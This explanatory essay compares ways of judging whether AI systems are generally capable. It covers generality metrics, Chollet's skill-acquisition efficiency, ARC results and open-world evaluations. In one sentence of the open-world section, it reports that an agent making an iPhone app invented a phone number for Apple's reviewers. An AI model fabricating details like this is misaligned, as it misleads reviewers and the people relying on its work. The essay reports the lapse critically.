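Another option is to score capability and breadth separately, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) propose in *General Intelligence Disentangled via a Generality Metric for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. Because every system has limits, they define a perfectly general system as one that succeeds at all tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails at all harder ones. A specialised system fails at some easy tasks while succeeding at some hard ones.

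The evaluator first gives every task a difficulty *h*, then plots ψ(*h*), the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

capability = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The spread measures how gradually the curve falls, and generality is its inverse:

spread = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose two systems attempt tasks with difficulties distributed evenly from 0 to 5. The first solves every task up to difficulty 3 and none above it. The second solves 60% of the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a mean score of 60% and a capability of 3. The first has a spread of √(9 − 9) = 0, so its generality is unlimited. The second has a spread of √(15 − 9) ≈ 2.4 and a generality of about 0.4.

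Unlike factor analysis, this measure does not need a population of other models, so correlations caused by shared training data cannot inflate it. Unlike the minimum, it also separates weak systems from narrow ones. A modest system that reliably handles easy tasks scores low on capability but high on generality. Hasan and colleagues' BART would score low on generality because it answered 93% of the MATH problems but failed every question in a science quiz that was easy for the best models.

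The result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. The share of people who fail a task may not reflect how hard it is for a machine. Multiplying large numbers, for example, is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, and language models have their own pattern of strengths. A poor measure of difficulty can make a broadly capable system look uneven. Like the other rules, this one covers only the tasks in the battery, so a developer who trained on all the easy and moderately difficult ones could produce the profile of a perfectly general system.

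## Deciding whether a pass shows general capability

A system that passes a well-run few-shot test has learned something from a handful of examples. It is tempting to conclude that the system has general capability, because a narrow system should need long practice at each task. If that were right, every broad system would learn from few examples and every narrow one would need many. Real systems come in all four combinations:

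| | Learns from few examples | Needs many examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | GPT-6 Astra: language, mathematics and unfamiliar games | T5: the varied language tasks of SuperGLUE, after fine-tuning on their training sets |
| **Narrow** | TabPFN: predicting missing values in tables | OpenAI Five: one video game, after 45,000 years of simulated play |

GPT-6 Astra's place in the table depends on its scores, since outsiders do not know how much practice on similar games its training included.

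### Skill bought with data or built-in knowledge

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a developer can "buy" skill at a task in two ways. One is to build in knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using methods its engineers had programmed for chess, and neither the program nor what they learned from building it was useful beyond similar board games. The other is to add data. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice, but it could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

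Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table that stores past situations, each with a good response. For each new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and gives its response. With unlimited data it could play any video game well, yet it would never get better at situations unlike those it had stored.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill by a method that is useless for anything else.

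Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. The measure applies to a chosen scope, or range of tasks, and takes three other quantities into account:

- **Priors:** the relevant information that the system has before it starts on a task.
- **Experience:** the relevant new information that it receives while learning the task.
- **Generalization difficulty:** how far the test goes beyond what the system needed for its training situations.

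In simplified form,

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)],

where value is how much the evaluator cares about a task. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through.

Chollet measures these quantities by the length of computer programs. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and H(*S*) its length in bits. Let *B* be the system before it starts on the task, and H(*S* | *B*) the length of the shortest program that can produce *S* with the help of *B*. Then

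priors = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | *B*)] / H(*S*).

If *S* is 100 bits long and a system needs only 10 more bits to produce it, the system's priors are 0.9. Experience is the sum of the further reductions that each new piece of data makes possible, also divided by H(*S*). If *T* is the shortest program that does perfectly in the training situations, then

difficulty = H(*S* | *T*, *B*) / H(*S*).

(Chollet's text calls this the share of the solution that *T* and *B* explain, but the formula gives the share they leave unexplained.)

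Suppose that two systems solve the same puzzle from the same three examples. The first already had most of the solution before it started, so the examples told it little. The second had to get more from the examples and work out more for itself:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Experience | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 0.05 | 1.00 |

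In these invented figures, both systems pass with three examples, although the second is about 19 times as efficient, so a few-shot score leaves out that difference. A few-shot requirement limits experience during the test but not priors. For a language model, priors in this sense include everything relevant it learned in training, because training came before the test.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet accepts that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge is impractical. He proposes instead to compare systems that have similar priors, can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill, and see which needed less experience. ARC puzzles were a first attempt at such a test.

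What the developer knew about the task beforehand also matters. If an engineer studies an IQ question and writes a program to solve it, the engineer has done the generalising. Chollet was unimpressed by suites such as GLUE and SuperGLUE for the same reason. Developers know the tasks in advance, so adding more tasks measures more skills but not the ability to acquire new ones. He thought a test of general ability needs a set of tasks that neither the system nor its developer has seen.

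### Narrow systems that learn from few examples

Some systems that solve ARC puzzles are narrow yet need few examples. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. It solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, while DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for a newer version, and cites a related model that reached 53.8% and 16.0% with a larger network and twice as many passes through the training data.

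The Tiny Recursive Model can only fill in grids. Jolicoeur-Martineau also had to train separate versions for Sudoku and mazes. The design that did best on Sudoku, with 87.4%, scored 0% on mazes.

Each ARC puzzle has only two or three examples, but the model was also trained on many other puzzles. For ARC-AGI-1, Jolicoeur-Martineau used 800 puzzles and 160 from a related set, and made 1,000 altered versions of each by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. This produced nearly a million puzzles from 960 originals. The training data included the examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Training took about three days on four powerful graphics cards, and *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this was far more computation than the ARC Prize competition allowed.

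Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found a further limitation in a public copy of the model. During training, the model learns a separate identification code for each puzzle. With the right codes it solved 40% of the 400 test puzzles, but with blank or random codes it solved none, even though the grids were the same. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the code may retrieve a stored program for each puzzle, rather like a lookup table, but they did not check this by examining the network's internals. The model can apply what it has learned to grids whose answers were withheld from training, but it apparently cannot attempt a new puzzle until someone has trained a code for it. Part of the 40% score came from taking a vote over the model's answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. With a single attempt, it solved 29.25%.

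Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, went further and removed the earlier practice altogether. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and starts from random weights on every puzzle. For about 20 minutes it adjusts a small network to reproduce all the grids it can see, while keeping this total as low as possible:

bits needed to describe the network's input + bits needed to correct its errors on the known grids

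A description that encodes several grids in few bits has probably captured the rule they share, so the network's output for the empty grid is a good guess at the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving, but it has strong priors. Liao and Gu designed the network to treat rotated, flipped and recoloured puzzles alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the training puzzles to improve this design, which may be one reason it did better on them. A standard image network that learned from the same few grids scored only 0.75%, so most of CompressARC's success comes from its design and the compression method. Liao and Gu's comparison also includes a brute-force search through possible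 rules, which learned nothing from data and solved 40% of a private set of puzzles.

Narrow few-shot learners are useful outside puzzles. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of TabPFN, which predicts missing values in a table. A doctor might give it a table of past patients' ages, test results and diagnoses, and ask for a new patient's likely diagnosis. TabPFN reads the whole table as a prompt, so this is in-context learning. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that on small and medium-sized tables, TabPFN does at least as well as carefully tuned decision trees, a standard method that has to be trained on each table separately.

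Its preparation was enormous. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts it at about 130 million artificial tables, each produced by a randomly chosen process. From these TabPFN learned to approximate

*p*(answer | new row, table) = ∫ *p*(answer | new row, φ) *p*(φ | table) *d*φ,

where φ is a process that could have produced the table. In other words, it averages the predictions of all such processes and gives more weight to those that fit the table better. TabPFN must learn each table's pattern from the rows in the prompt, so it does more than recognise a familiar task. But *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that networks of this type work on a real table only to the extent that it resembles the artificial ones. "Few" is also generous here, since the original TabPFN accepted up to 1,000 rows, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

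Researchers built narrow few-shot learners, called "meta-learners", well before GPT-3. They trained each one on thousands of small problems from one family, such as telling handwritten characters apart. A meta-learner trained on handwritten characters could recognise a new character from one or a few examples but could not do anything else.

| System | Material for each new task | Earlier preparation |
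|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | The labelled rows of one table | About 130 million artificial tables |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Two or three examples, in 1,000 altered versions | 960 puzzles for ARC-AGI-1, in 1,000 altered versions each |
| CompressARC | The examples in one puzzle | No data, but a network designed for such puzzles |
| Meta-learners | One or a few examples | Thousands of problems from the same family |

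### Broad systems that need many examples

A system can also handle many tasks but need many examples to learn them. T5, for example, needed SuperGLUE's labelled training sets. Prompted models can need fine-tuning for some tasks, such as judging whether a series of steps leads back to the start. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that language models adapted to tables do worse than specialised table models when enough training data is available. This is only indirect evidence, because the comparison concerns accuracy with plenty of data rather than how many examples the models need.

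If a system fails to learn one task from five examples, that is weak evidence about how broad it is. The clearest example is people, who are the usual standard for general intelligence yet need years to learn the piano or a foreign language. Chollet points out that human abilities are also uneven. People can find a nearly shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and always relative to a scope, and that even human intelligence is specialised.

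### Two ways to rescue the few-shot criterion

A defender of the few-shot criterion could require success on several unrelated families of tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model and TabPFN would then fail. But a developer who knew the families could bundle a narrow system for each. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to choose the families in secret after the developer had submitted the system.

With that change, breadth and secrecy provide nearly all the protection against narrow systems. The limit on examples is still useful because it separates fast learners from slow ones among the broad systems. If the evaluator supplied 100,000 labelled examples from each secret family, a system like T5 could pass by fine-tuning on them, but it would probably fail with only five.

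The other way is to count everything the developer did to prepare the system, as Chollet's definition requires. The 130 million tables would then count against TabPFN, and the practice puzzles against the Tiny Recursive Model. CompressARC is harder to assess this way because its preparation consists of design decisions, and there is no practical way to compare a design decision with a million puzzles.

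A different difficulty with language models is that the evaluator would have to find out how much of the training data was relevant to each task, and usually only the developer could do that. Only relevant knowledge counts as a prior, so a model is penalised little for knowing French when the task is a grid puzzle.

Even a perfect account of a system's preparation would not be enough, because it would measure efficiency only within the chosen scope. If that scope were ARC puzzles, CompressARC might count as more intelligent than a language model that had trained on millions of similar puzzles. It would rank lower only if the scope included language, mathematics and other things that people do. Both ways of fixing the few-shot criterion therefore depend on the breadth requirement. Counting preparation improves on a simple few-shot rule because it can expose skill that a developer produced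 through extensive preparation, but it cannot replace testing many kinds of task.

### The case for measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind tests of it. Generality is the aim that a system should do well across a wide range of tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent that range. Realism is the belief that a single underlying property, intelligence, explains success. They keep only the first, which they define as

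generality = average of *f*(*t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*,

where *f*(*t*) is the system's score on task *t* and *Q* is the distribution of tasks that matter.

They support their case partly by comparing models' ARC-AGI scores with their ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and their scores on question answering and other practical tasks. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not necessarily do better elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who uses ARC-AGI scores to choose a model for everyday work. It is weaker evidence that the puzzles measure nothing important, because LMArena ratings come from people voting for the answer they prefer, which doesn't test how quickly a model learns. Chollet had also said that a good benchmark should be shown to correlate with success in real tasks, so the two sides agree on what kind of evidence matters.

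Dhar and colleagues also offer a thought experiment about three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and succeeds. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity fits the conflicting demands of the three sports. They conclude that an engineer can pursue generality without assuming that some sports represent the others or that a general athletic intelligence exists.

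The example is less helpful on the question of cheating, because the successful engineer knew all three sports in advance and prepared the robot for each, which is what Chollet means by buying skill. To find out whether the robot is general in Chollet's sense, someone would have to test it on a sport the engineer hadn't prepared it for, such as tennis.

Dhar and colleagues argue mathematically that testing on *n* independent tasks reduces the error in estimating average performance by a factor of about √*n*. Suppose a model's accuracy varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its accuracy on one randomly chosen task could easily be 20 points away from its overall accuracy, whereas the average of 25 tasks has a standard error of 20 / √25 = 4 points.

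Their final formula is too optimistic, however. It says that with *n* tasks and *m* questions per task, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*), so extra questions could make up for missing tasks. But an earlier step in their proof has two separate error terms, one proportional to 1/√*m* and the other to 1/√*n*. Adding questions to each task doesn't reduce the second, just as testing a system on more handball questions doesn't show how well it would answer questions about polo. The argument also assumes that evaluators can draw tasks at random from *Q*, and nobody has defined *Q* for a system that might do any kind of work.

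Dhar and colleagues also use "generality" in two senses. They first define it as average performance, but then argue that an average alone is inadequate and adopt Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of how sharply success falls as tasks get harder.

Dhar and colleagues' best argument is that an evaluator can observe wide and reliable performance without settling what intelligence is. Correlations between scores may come from overlapping demands among the tasks, and a hidden property adds nothing to the evaluation if the scores already give users the information they need. This argument works well for users whose tasks will stay much the same. If the tasks keep changing, how the system acquired its skills matters, because a system that needed 100,000 examples for each old task will probably need as many for the next one. Dhar and colleagues want evaluators to add new tasks as they emerge,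 which would bring their tests closer to Chollet's.

### Testing on real work

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for a developer to train on. This criticism applies both to requiring few-shot ability and to requiring good performance across many benchmarks. Real work involves unclear instructions, other people and unexpected obstacles, and even a hundred benchmarks will mostly leave these out, whether or not they limit the number of examples.

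Benchmarks can also understate a system's ability. An agent may fail because a website's check for human users blocks it, or because the evaluator cannot afford to run it for days. Kapoor and colleagues therefore propose adding "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators then study the record of what it did instead of relying on a score.

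In the first trial, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store, which included publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and waiting for approval. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention by a person after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

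The trial shows that an agent could carry a small software project through to publication. It doesn't test generality, because it was a single project of a common kind and the developer may well have trained the agent on similar work. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such open-world trials are hard to reproduce and can't be used to rank models. A single success is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed, and human help can make the agent look more independent than it was. Open-world trials are most useful for finding out what is possible and for noticing behaviour that a benchmark would not record.

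### What each side would accept as evidence

Chollet would want a system to learn unfamiliar tasks to a human level with about as much practice as a person needs and without extra built-in knowledge. In December 2024 Chollet also gave a more practical sign that general AI has arrived, which is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues judged in January 2026 that this had not happened. Models have since mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, so the next step is to see whether the designers can still find such tasks. This practical test is a test of breadth in which people trying to defeat the system choose the tasks, and it doesn't limit how much the system can prepare beforehand.

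Dhar and colleagues would accept consistently good performance on a varied, regularly updated sample of tasks as evidence of general capability, however the system had acquired its skills. They would not count a high score on puzzles unless the system also did well on other tasks. Kapoor and colleagues would look for completed real projects, with the logs, costs and every human intervention recorded, and preferably the success rate over repeated attempts.

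An experiment could test whether few-shot ability helps predict real-world success once breadth is taken into account. Researchers would measure a few dozen models' average scores on an ordinary battery of benchmarks, their few-shot scores on secret and unrelated families of tasks, and their success in new real-world projects. If, among models with similar battery averages, those with better few-shot scores did better in the projects, that would support Chollet's view that efficient learning matters in its own right. If they did no better, Dhar and colleagues would have good reason to say that the few-shot scores added nothing useful. With 30 models, 20 projects each and $1,000 per project, the real-world part would cost about $600,000, not including payment for experts to read the logs.
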